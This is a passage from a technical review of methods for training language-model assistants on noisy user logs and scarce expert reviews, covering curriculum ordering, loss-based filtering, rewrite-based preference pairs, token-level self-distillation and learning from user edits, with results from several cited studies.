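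To detect negative transfer, the developers should train the same network twice, once on the reviews alone and once on both sources, and compare the explicit heads on the same held-out reviews. Both versions need equally careful tuning, because a badly tuned baseline could hide the damage. A third version, trained with the log's labels randomly shuffled, would show whether any gain comes from what users did or from the extra training.

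Joint training can raise overall accuracy while lowering it on a small category of reviews. Suppose refusals make up 5% of the reviews, and joint training raises accuracy on everything else from 80% to 84% but lowers it on refusals from 85% to 65%. Overall accuracy rises from about 80% to 83%. A random sample of 400 held-out reviews would include only about 20 refusals, and a drop from 17 correct to 13 could easily be chance. With 100 held-out refusals, a drop from 85 correct to 65 would be hard to dismiss as chance.

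## Training in stages

Developers can train on the two sources in turn rather than at once, usually starting with the log and finishing with the expert reviews. Researchers call this a curriculum, but they also use the word for two other practices, and evidence for one practice is often cited to support another.

### Three meanings of "curriculum"

*Noisy-first training* orders data by source. The assistant's developers would train on the million logged exchanges, then on the reviews. *Easy-first training* orders data by difficulty. The model would first learn to prefer working code to code that crashes, then learn to compare two plausible tax answers. *Self-paced training* selects the next examples based on the model's results, and a common rule is to keep those on which the model's loss is low.

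Easy-first and noisy-first training can put the same data in opposite orders. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had a large language model label pairs of summaries that people had already compared. The model's labels were less accurate on the pairs that people had been less sure about. Easy-first training therefore tends to put the noisiest labels last, while noisy-first training puts them first. Only one of the experiments described below orders data by the source of the feedback.

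### Why the log can go first

In a simple example, a model has one adjustable number. Enough training on clean labels would set it to 1.0, but training on the log alone sets it to 1.2 because the log has a systematic error. Each training step on clean labels removes a tenth of the remaining error, and the developers can take only ten such steps. If the model starts at zero, these steps reduce its error from 1 to 0.35 (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If it first trains on the log and starts at 1.2, they reduce its error from 0.2 to 0.07. Starting from zero, the model would need about 15 more clean steps to reach the same error. In the reverse order, a long final stage on the log would return the model to 1.2 and erase what it had learned from the clean labels.

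The advantage disappears if clean training continues long enough. After 100 clean steps, both models are within 0.0001 of the right answer. The same holds for any *strictly convex* loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. If training on the final objective reaches that point, neither the starting point nor the earlier training data affects the result.

Order can matter for a language model because neither condition holds. Its loss has many low points, and the one it reaches depends partly on where it starts. It also can't train for long on a couple of thousand reviews without memorising them. The result then depends on the stopping time and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If each clean step removes a share η of the error, then after *n* steps the adjustable number is

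$$\theta_n=\theta_{\text{clean}}+(1-\eta)^n\,(\theta_{\text{log}}-\theta_{\text{clean}})$$

This is a weighted average of the two answers, with a weight of (1 − η)ⁿ on the log. At η = 0.1, the log's weight is 35% after ten steps and 4.7% after 29, which is close to the best weight in the earlier calculation for a log with a five-point bias. At η = 0.01, its weight is still 90% after ten steps. Two teams could therefore use the same data in the same order and end up with very different models if they chose a different η or number of steps.

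Stopping early can even be more accurate than training to the end, because the reviews are only a sample. Suppose the correct value is 1.0 but the reviews, by chance, give 0.9. Full training would end at 0.9, an error of 0.1, while ten steps from 1.2 would end at 1.005, an error of 0.005.

The noisy stage does harm wherever the log is worse than the starting model. Most developers start from a model that already refuses some requests sensibly. If its setting for refusals is 0.9 and the log would move it to 2.0, ten clean steps leave an error of 0.35, compared with 0.035 without the noisy stage. Developers should therefore correct or remove the log's labels on refusals before the noisy stage, rather than rely on the reviews to repair the damage.

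### A schedule for the assistant

Suppose the developers keep 400 of the 2,000 reviews for the final test and use another 200 to guide decisions during training, which leaves 1,400 to train on. They also remove those 600 exchanges from the log so that the model doesn't train on answers they use to judge it. One possible schedule raises the share of reviews in four stages.

| Share of reviews | Reviews used | Logged exchanges used | Main decision |
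|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 999,400 | When to leave the log: stop once the loss on the 200 guide reviews stops falling |
| 5% | 1,400 | 26,600 | Which exchanges to keep: prefer topics where users and experts usually agree |
| 25% | 1,400 | 4,200 | How far to lower the learning rate |
| 100% | 1,400 | 0 | When to stop, or whether to skip this stage |

The model sees each review at most three times, so it has little chance to memorise any of them. If its loss on the guide reviews still rises, the developers should go back to the last version before the rise.

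*Forgetting* is harder to spot. The model may get worse at routine questions that the log covered well and the reviews barely touch. A rising loss on the whole log doesn't prove this, because the model is supposed to move away from users' labels on refusals. The developers could instead measure the loss on a sample of exchanges about topics where users and experts agree. If it rises there too, the later stages need more of the log or smaller steps.

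With 200 guide reviews and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so the developers will be able to detect only large changes. That is a reason to keep the schedule simple, since every extra stage adds decisions that they can't settle with so few reviews. They should include among the alternatives they try a two-stage version that trains on the log and then on the reviews.

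### Search behaviour before human labels

In *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering*, Shou, Bo and colleagues (2020) used this order with a similar imbalance between sources. They worked with a commercial search engine that shows one passage above its results as a direct answer. Users rated fewer than one in 100,000 of these answers, and negative ratings outnumbered positive ones by 17 to 1.

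Clicks were a poor guide to relevance because a reader who finds the answer in the passage has no reason to click on it. More than two-thirds of the relevant passages got no clicks. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to judge relevance from 14 measures of behaviour, such as time spent on the results page and clicks on other results. They trained and tested it on 18,000 question-and-passage pairs that crowdworkers had labelled, each shown to users about 50 times. The model was right 68% of the time, compared with 54% for the click rate alone.

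They used this model to label four million pairs, then trained the language model BERT on those labels and afterward on human labels. The table shows the trained model's AUC for telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

| Human labels in the last stage | Human labels only | After 4 million click labels | After 4 million behaviour-model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.3% | 72.2% | 76.5% |
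| 10,000 | 71.8% | 73.9% | 78.2% |
| 20,000 | 72.5% | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| 30,000 | 75.3% | 77.9% | 81.0% |

BERT did better with 800 noisy labels for every human label than it had with 30,000 human labels alone. Shou and colleagues say this matches the full dataset with a sixth of the labels, but they don't count the 18,000 labels used to build the behaviour model. With those included, the saving is closer to a quarter. However, the same behaviour model worked without changes in French and German, so those 18,000 labels could be shared across languages.

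A noisy first stage didn't always help. Training first on half a million click labels lowered the AUC reached with 5,000 human labels from 69.3% to 67.4%. Even with the better labels, the gains flattened out at around four million pairs. Adding 25,000 human labels then raised AUC by 4.5 points, which suggests that many of the errors in the noisy labels were systematic. If the 32% of labels that were wrong had been wrong at random, four million noisy labels would have been about as useful as 500,000 clean ones, and another 25,000 human labels would hardly have mattered.

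The study shows that behavioural data can help a model when human labels are scarce. It doesn't show that the order mattered, because Shou and colleagues never tried mixing the two sources or reversing the order. Their behavioural labels also pooled many people's reactions to the same passage, while each answer in the assistant's log usually has one reader.

### Easy examples before hard ones

Experiments on preference data have tested order more directly, but they arrange the examples by difficulty. Curriculum-RLAIF, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, trains a reward model on pairs that a language model writes. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model takes the place of the human judges. Training has four equal stages:

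1. One answer comes from a prompt that asks for a good answer and the other from a prompt that asks for a bad one.
2. A deliberately bad answer is paired with an ordinary one.
3. A deliberately good answer is paired with an ordinary one.
4. Both answers are ordinary, and a large language model picks the better.

The first three stages don't need a judge, because the prompts determine which answer should rank higher. When GPT-4o checked the pairs in the two middle stages, it reversed the ranking in between 4% and 9% of them for Llama-3-8B.

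The researchers trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers with those of the original model. These are the win rates for Llama-3-8B.

| Training data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Four stages, hardest first | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| Four stages, shuffled | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| Four stages, easiest first | 93% | 95% | 92% |

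The easy-first order beat the shuffled stages by seven or eight points, and the reversed order did worst. But the shuffled version rearranged whole stages, not individual pairs, so the model still trained on one kind of pair at a time and may have ended on an unhelpful one. Lin and colleagues don't report results for mixing all the pairs at random, so some of the gap could come from a badly chosen last stage rather than from going from easy to hard.

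Their best order also ends with the noisiest labels, whereas noisy-first training would start with them. This is possibly because the pairs in the last stage are the most like what the policy writes. The data in a final stage may need to be relevant as well as clean, and expert reviews of old answers could become less relevant as the assistant changes.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a better control. They rated each preference pair by the complexity of its prompt, measured as how much the probability of the text varies across ten sampled answers, and by the gap between a judge's scores for the two answers. They divided each scale into thirds, which gave a grid of nine groups. The best fixed order for the main dataset moved diagonally through the grid, from simple prompts whose answers scored far apart to complex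 prompts whose answers scored close together. In a self-paced version, after each stage, training moved to the unused group whose held-out loss had fallen most during that stage.

They trained Llama-3-8B on about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and scored its conversations on MT-Bench, which has a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 8.15 |
| Nine stages with pairs assigned at random | 8.08 |
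| Stages ordered by the gap between answers only | 8.28 |
| Both scales, best fixed order | 8.48 |
| Both scales, self-paced | 8.52 |

Scores varied by about 0.05 between runs. The random-order version used the same pairs and training procedure, so the 0.40 difference between it and the best fixed order is good evidence that order can matter. Letting the model set the pace added almost nothing, and the model followed a path close to the fixed one. With 20% of the labels flipped, standard DPO lost 0.47 points and the fixed curriculum lost 0.30.

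Li and colleagues also found that gradual transitions helped. The score fell from 8.48 to 8.38 when they didn't carry some examples over from each stage to the next. This result mildly supports raising the share of reviews in steps.

### Order or filtering

An easy-first curriculum can look successful simply because the model spends most of its training on good examples. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* by comparing three ways of running DPO: on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. They measured each pair's difficulty by training models on half the data and calculating the loss on the other half, so they never scored a pair with a model trained on it.

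Performance fell when training reached the hard pairs, and shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them. Most of the gain therefore came from leaving out the hard pairs. The researchers also mixed randomly chosen examples into each sorted batch, in case the model was forgetting the easy pairs, but this made no difference.

Gao and colleagues' final method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback. It raised Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 test from 12.5% to 28.9%, or from 15.1% to 27.1% after adjusting for answer length. For Llama-3-8B, the gain was 9.8 points, or 6.7 after the adjustment. They acknowledge that the method favours longer answers.

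Flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the drop in performance, so mislabelling alone doesn't explain it. The best share of the data to keep also rose with model size, from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, so some pairs that hurt the small model were useful to the large one. A developer who removes hard examples once and keeps the filtered dataset for years may be discarding examples the next model could learn from.

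These results are hard to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues, who trained on all of the same public dataset and still benefited from ordering it by difficulty. The two teams defined difficulty differently, and Li and colleagues didn't test stopping training before the hardest groups. Their ordering may have made the hard pairs useful, or it may only have limited the harm those pairs did.

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of filtering and ordering text in *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a language model learns from general text. They trained more than 200 small models, sorting the text by measures such as length and variety of vocabulary. Easy-first training was faster at the start but lost most of its lead by the end. To find out why some models peaked early, the researchers took the text each had seen up to its peak,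 shuffled it and trained a new model on it. The new models did better than models trained on a random sample of all the text but worse than those that had seen the same text in order, which showed that filtering and order both contributed.

Sorting by *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, left the strangest and noisiest text until last, and performance dropped in the later stages. The curriculum was most useful as a warm-up. After an easy-first stage, the researchers continued with ordinary shuffled text, and the models finished as much as 3.5% ahead of the baseline.

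The assistant's developers can apply the same test with only one more training run. If a staged run beats plain joint training, they should train again on the same examples, each used the same number of times but in random order. If the result is as good, the improvement came from the choice of data, and they can drop the schedule.

### Users as stepping stones

The order of training matters most clearly when a model can't learn a task from where it starts. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated running and hopping robots for 12 or 100 scripted users, each of whom preferred a certain speed and, in some tests, a certain energy use or height. Each user had a separate reward model. Some rewards were easy to improve from an untrained policy, but a user who wanted a very fast robot gave almost the same low reward to every slow one, so early training had no useful signal.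 Satisfaction for one such user stayed at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after eight times as much training.

Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, trains a policy for a user who is easier to satisfy and saves it. It then picks the worst-served user among those whom some saved policy already serves passably, and continues training from the saved policy that suits that user best. Because it can return to any saved policy, training branches like a tree. Average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative, and training for 100 users took 1.6 hours instead of 22 or more. Satisfaction dropped sharply when the researchers randomised the training order for users who were hard to satisfy.

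This supports easy-first training for reinforcement learning, where a policy learns only from what it already manages to do. It has little bearing on whether to train on a log before expert reviews, because the scripted users differed in what they wanted, not in how trustworthy they were. Both of the assistant's sources also include written answers to learn from, so the model is less likely to get stuck at the start.

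### Choosing examples by their loss

Networks usually learn common patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so a high loss early in training can indicate a wrong label. However, dropping high-loss examples is risky if the model being trained also calculates the loss. Once that model has learned something false, correct labels that contradict the error will have a high loss and be dropped.

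Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tried to avoid this with Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model picks the pairs with the lowest loss for the other to train on. The method drops 20% or 30% of every batch, depending on the amount of noise, and sorts the pairs from easy to hard before each pass through the data. The researchers trained the models on human preference data with some labels flipped at random, then measured accuracy on RewardBench.

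| Method | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model filters its own data | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Easy-first order, no filter | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Two models filter for each other, no order | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Both filter and order | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Removing the filter lowered the score by three to four points and removing the order lowered it by two to three, so both contributed here too. A model that filtered its own data gained the least. Averaging two separately trained models gave only 68.8%, so the benefit came from exchanging data and not just from having a second model.

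When 40% of the labels were flipped at random, 83% of the pairs in the high-loss group were mislabeled, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model. The 83% is impressive, but about one in six of those pairs still had a correct label. Random flips are also the easiest kind of error to find this way. A second model offers much less protection against systematic errors, because both models learn them from the same data.

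Once both models have learned to predict that users will be satisfied with only 20% of correct refusals, a correct "good" label on a refusal has a loss of −log 0.2, or 1.61, while a wrong "bad" label has a loss of 0.22. Both models would then drop the rare, correct labels, the same risk as with SelectiveRM. A billing answer that both models predict 95% of users will like has a loss of only 0.05 when the label is "good". It passes the filter every time but is so easy that the models learn almost nothing from it.

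The danger is greatest when developers combine noisy-first training with loss-based selection. By the time the model trains on the expert reviews, it has already learned the log's mistakes, and the reviews that would correct them have some of the highest losses in the dataset. The developers should therefore filter only the log and keep every review, however high its loss. They can still run the filter over the reviews as a check. If it would drop 10% of the verdicts on billing but 60% of those on refusals, it isn't safe to use on refusals in the log either.

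## Learning from what users write in reply

The methods described so far reduce a typed complaint to a label, such as "bad" or a score of 1. This discards most of what the user wrote. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." A negative label would count against the whole answer, including the correct first word. The reply shows that the mistake was adding the last three words.

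Researchers have used this extra information in three main ways: asking a model to rewrite the answer, measuring how the reply changes the probability of each word, and learning from users' own edits. They disagree about whether the content of replies improves training.

### Rewriting the answer

In Jin and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), the model revises its earlier answer in light of the user's next message. The revision supplies the second answer that the log lacks, so the two answers can form a preference pair for DPO, with the revision marked as better. In the billing example, where the user replied "I asked about March", the model would write a new answer about March and learn to prefer it to the old one as a response to the original question.

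The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations from 1,268 WildChat users. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, they first replaced its logged answers with ones from Llama. As a result, a user's complaint may not apply to the replacement answer. For example, a user who told ChatGPT that its essay was too short might have been satisfied with Llama's.

OpenAI's o3 model then compared each trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones in conversations the team had kept out of training. The first three columns of results show how often o3 preferred the trained model. The last two show scores on standard tests, with the AlpacaEval 2 score adjusted for answer length.

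| Training | Fits the user's preferences | Follows instructions | Overall | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| New answers written without the user's reply | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the reply | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

The middle row uses the same procedure, except that the model writes its new answer without seeing the old one or the user's reply. This version achieves 13.8 points of the 19.5-point overall gain, so the old answer and the reply together add 5.7. On the two standard tests, they add only about one point. They help more when the model also gets a short profile of the user's preferences while answering, which raises the overall score to 54.9% with guided rewrites and 47.3% without them.

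Ten people also compared answers, judging 50 each, and preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained Llama 72.6% of the time. They did not compare it with the model from the middle row, so their preference doesn't show how much the replies contributed.

### The filter behind the gains

Jin and colleagues discarded many of their preference pairs before training. A reward model scored the original answer and the rewrite in each pair, and the team dropped any pair in which the rewrite scored lower. They also dropped pairs whose original answer was short or scored very badly, and pairs with a large gap between the two scores, because these often come from unclear prompts.

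| Training data | Gain on users' conversations | Gain on standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Without filtering | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |
| With filtering | 23.4 points | 17.7 points |

Almost all of the benefit depends on the filter. The filtered gains don't exactly match the team's main results, which imply gains of 22.4 and 22.1 points, but this discrepancy is far smaller than the difference between the rows.

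The filter in turn depends on explicit feedback, because its reward model, Athene-RM-8B, learned from preferences that people gave deliberately. The user's reply suggests a change, and the reward model's score determines whether it is accepted. RLHI therefore combines the two kinds of feedback, even though the paper presents it as learning from ordinary conversation.

The team also used the reward model without any replies, to rank several sampled answers to each prompt. Training on the best and worst answers gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 77.0%, more than twice the score with guided rewrites. On users' own conversations, though, this version scored 47.9% overall, below the 52.0% for guided rewrites. The replies seem to help most with learning what particular users want.

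The assistant's developers could use the explicit head of their own reward model as the filter, since it learns from the expert reviews. This filter won't catch every bad pair. For example, Jin and colleagues counted the follow-up question about hoods and social classes as feedback. A rewrite that covers social classes may well score higher than the original answer. If it does, the pair passes the filter, and the model learns that a good answer to the first question was a poor one.

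Jin and colleagues also report a reasoning experiment with simulated users, in which average accuracy on four tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The team took 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems in which human annotators had already marked each step as right or wrong, then generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." The comments never gave the correction, but they identified the first wrong step as reliably as the annotators had. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of expert reviews than of logs of real users' replies.

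### Scoring each word

A preference pair still treats the whole original answer as worse. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* proposes a more precise method called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). *Distillation* trains one model to imitate another. In *self-distillation*, a model learns to imitate the way it behaves when it has extra information, in this case the user's reply.

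The method gives a score to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, in the original answer:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here *x* is the conversation up to the answer, *o* is the user's reply, *y*ᵢ is the *i*th token, and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the tokens before it. The same model calculates both probabilities. For the upper one, its prompt also contains the reply, with a note that this is a future message to take into account. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

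The probabilities below are invented, but they show how the YES or NO example works.

| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.63 | −0.11 |

The first word, "YES", was fine, so its score is slightly positive. The comma gets a large penalty because the model would have stopped there if it had seen the complaint. The word "water" gets only a small penalty, since some continuation is likely after a comma. After training, the model is more likely to end the answer after "YES" instead of adding a comma, even when nobody has complained.

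SDPO only has to calculate the probabilities of an existing answer twice. It doesn't have to generate a new answer, and it doesn't need a reward model or a classifier to identify complaints.

### Results of SDPO

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat chosen because its conversations contain feedback. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

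| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, maths and coding | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

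Most scores rose, usually by two points or less. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and the clearest loss, 1.2 points on maths and coding. The researchers suggest that smaller models interpret replies less reliably. With 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 0.6 on maths and coding.

The answers in these logs came from older OpenAI models, so the researchers checked whether the gains came from imitating those models. Training Qwen3-4B to reproduce the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9, which rules out that explanation. They did not train on answers paired with randomly chosen replies, a comparison that would show how much of the gain depends on what users wrote.

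They did examine individual cases in which the reply had nothing to do with the answer. In one, the model drafts an email and the user then asks for 27 × 4. The scores were close to zero throughout, so training would hardly change the model. Occasionally an unrelated reply produced slightly positive scores. Near-zero scores are useful when most replies in a log are neutral, but the evidence is a small set of illustrative examples.

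SDPO can also adapt a model to one person's tastes. Qwen3-4B learned from a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's over 85% of the time. However, Qwen3-8B was both the user and the judge, and it used the same written description in both roles. The simulated user's replies were also always relevant and consistent, unlike those of many real users.

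### When the user is wrong

SDPO's effect depends on how much the user's reply changes the probabilities the model assigns to its original response. Suppose the assistant refuses to hand over somebody else's medical records and the user writes "Just give me the file." If the model would refuse again after reading this, the probabilities barely change and training does little harm. If it would give in, the words of the refusal get negative scores, and the model becomes more likely to comply the first time. The method could therefore strengthen any existing tendency to yield to pressure.

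The researchers acknowledge that SDPO doesn't distinguish harmless replies from adversarial ones, and suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the reply. Before training, the assistant's developers could check for the problem by calculating the scores for refusals that experts approved but users complained about. If the scores are strongly negative, they would leave out such exchanges.

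The paper also offers a theoretical argument that SDPO increases the user's unstated reward. Under idealised assumptions about users and models, the average score of a whole answer is

$$r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

where *r* is the reward. But the second term also depends on the answer. If a user would value one answer ten points more than another whatever reply followed, both terms would be ten points higher and the two answers would get the same score. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that better answers score higher.

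### The form of the feedback

The wording of the extra information also affects which tokens SDPO penalises. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on maths problems and compared feedback in the form of a complete reference solution with a critique written by a larger model that had seen the reference. The critique copied the correct steps word for word and changed only the wrong ones.

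The reference solution produced negative scores for almost every token, even when the small model's solution was correct, because the reference phrased the steps differently. The critique produced negative scores mainly near the mistake. Average accuracy was 35.8% with the critique and 30.6% with the reference solution. A third model, trained only on whether its final answers were right, reached 19.7%. The test had 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy used those same problems to pick the best version of each model, so the gap of about five points between the two kinds of feedback could be partly luck. The pattern in the token scores is more informative than that gap.

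The developers could use each corrected answer from the expert reviews as the extra information in SDPO. Experts should edit the assistant's answer and leave the correct parts unchanged, because if they rewrite it from scratch, training will penalise good sentences that they happened to phrase differently.

### Learning from edited drafts

Users of writing and coding assistants often make such edits themselves. *Coactive learning*, a framework from 2012 that researchers had applied to search engines and robots, treats an edit as a small improvement without assuming that the result is ideal. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, adapted it to language models. If *y* is the draft, *ȳ* the edited version and *y*\* the best possible answer, they assume that

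$$R(\bar y)-R(y)\ge\alpha\,[R(y^*)-R(y)]-\xi$$

where *R* is the user's reward, α is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves, and ξ allows for edits that fall short. Suppose a draft is worth 50 points to the user, the best answer is worth 100, and the edited draft is worth 60. The edit has achieved a fifth of the possible improvement, so α can be 0.2 with no allowance for error.

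Tucker and colleagues prove a limit on how far the policy's answers fall below the best possible ones:

$$\text{average shortfall}\le\frac{\bar\xi+\bar\Delta}{\alpha}$$

Here ξ̄ is the average allowance for bad edits, and Δ̄ is the average loss from ranking drafts and edits wrongly. Small improvements are enough to learn from, but more data can't make up for systematically bad edits, because it can reduce Δ̄ but not ξ̄. If α is 0.2 and edits fall short by two points on average, the guarantee can never be better than ten points, however many edits the developers collect.

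One algorithm uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the edited version of each draft over the original. In tests on film reviews, summaries and assistant conversations, it learned faster than the usual approach, in which the model writes both answers and a person picks the better one. Edits can lead the model to explore responses it would rarely have written on its own.

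The same edit can serve as training data in other ways. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three, which differ in how they treat a draft that the user leaves unchanged. The last column follows from the paper's formulas.

| Use of the edit | What the policy learns | Effect of an unchanged draft |
|---|---|---|
| As an example | To reproduce the edited version | Trains the policy to repeat its draft |
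| As a preference | To prefer the edited version to the draft | None, since the two are identical |
| As a cost | To avoid drafts that need many changes | Counts as a perfect draft |

Training the model to copy the edited version works well if users fix everything, but training it to prefer the edited version to the original is safer if they fix only part of it. A penalty based on the amount of editing ignores what the user wrote. It also counts an unedited draft as fully satisfactory, even if the user gave up on it.

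Misra and colleagues found that no single way of using the edits was best in all conditions. They therefore trained several policies and, after deployment, chose among them by how much users edited each one's drafts, while still occasionally trying the others. This combination did better than any single method, but the users were again simulated.

### The dispute over reply content

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether the content of complaints improves training. They took answers from WildChat and LMSYS that had apparently drawn complaints, and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either from the user's request alone or from the request, the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to reproduce 20,000 new answers of each kind. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on WildBench, which has longer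 and more complex ones.

| Log and trained model | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results in three of the four comparisons on short questions and worsened them in all four on complex ones. On WildBench, Vicuna fell below 26.0, its score before the training.

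One likely reason is that users often complain that a response lacks something they hadn't asked for. In the earlier pasta example, the new recipe would be vegan, but training would pair it with the original request, so the model would learn to add requirements the user never stated. Liu and colleagues suggest that this does more harm on WildBench, where most questions already state clearly what the user wants.

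Comparisons of the new answers fit this explanation. A reward model given only the original request scored the answer written with the complaint higher in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. When the model was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 48% and 44%. The answers written with the complaint had evidently incorporated it, but even when the model was given the complaint, they did no better than answers written without it.

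The labels were also poor. In the test described earlier, 39% of the turns that their classifier flagged as feedback contained none. If that rate held here, about 8,000 of the 20,000 supposed complaints contained no feedback. The team also did not use a reward model to filter the results, and RLHI gained little without its filter. Liu and colleagues' findings are therefore stronger evidence against training on raw complaints than against using complaints at all.

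### Whether judges miss real fixes

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the evaluation is at fault. They took 1,000 real complaints that a model had judged relevant to anyone asking the same question. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised the original answers, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger Gemini model then checked whether each revision resolved the complaint. In a separate test, the stronger model chose the better of the two revisions.

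| Measure | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint resolved, revised without it | 70% | 26% |
| Complaint resolved, revised with it | 89% | 53% |
| Judge chose the revision made with the complaint, all cases | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge chose the revision made with the complaint, decisive cases | 34% | 54% |

In 215 cases for the large model and 274 for the small one, only the revision made using the complaint resolved it. These cases are decisive because, if the check was right, the judge should have chosen that revision every time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that judges overlook real corrections and reward polished writing instead.

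The results on real conversations don't fully support this conclusion, because the two tests gave the judge different information. The judge saw the user's complaint when checking whether a revision resolved it, but not when choosing between revisions. It may have picked the other revision only because it lacked this information about what the user wanted. The check also counts a revision as a success when it follows a mistaken complaint. For example, if a user wrongly insists that a payment is due on the fifth, a revision that changes the date to the fifth passes.

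The check is also unreliable on real data. A human annotator and the judge showed little agreement on whether complaints were resolved (kappa = 0.24), so many of the supposedly decisive cases may not have been decisive. The rise from 70% to 89% shows that a model usually follows a complaint it is given, but it is weaker evidence that the answers became more correct.

The team's experiments with inserted errors are more convincing. The correct fix was known, and kappa was 0.81. In the decisive cases, the judge chose the corrected answer 80.9% of the time for the small model but only 54.6% for the large one. When it compared an original answer with a copy that differed only by the inserted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. The judge could recognise these errors but often missed them when the answers also differed in other ways, which supports the claim that judges undervalue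 some real fixes.

It is less clear that this bias explains Liu and colleagues' training results. The same GPT-4 judge, with the same instructions, scored answers to both the short and the complex questions, so the bias would have to be much stronger on the complex ones. That is possible, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model judged corrections less accurately when it couldn't have fixed the error itself (72.2%, compared with 87.7% when it could). But Mistral's fall from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench seems too large to come from judging errors alone, and the unrequested additions are a simpler explanation.

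Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only revisions. They expect the same pattern in training, but a model that fixes an answer after reading a complaint won't necessarily write better answers to other questions. SDPO provides some evidence on training from two tests that don't use a judge. IFEval checks instructions that a program can verify, such as word limits, and MMLU-Pro has an answer key. Across the four models, scores on these tests changed by between −0.1 and +1.3 points, so any benefit from training on replies is small on these measures.

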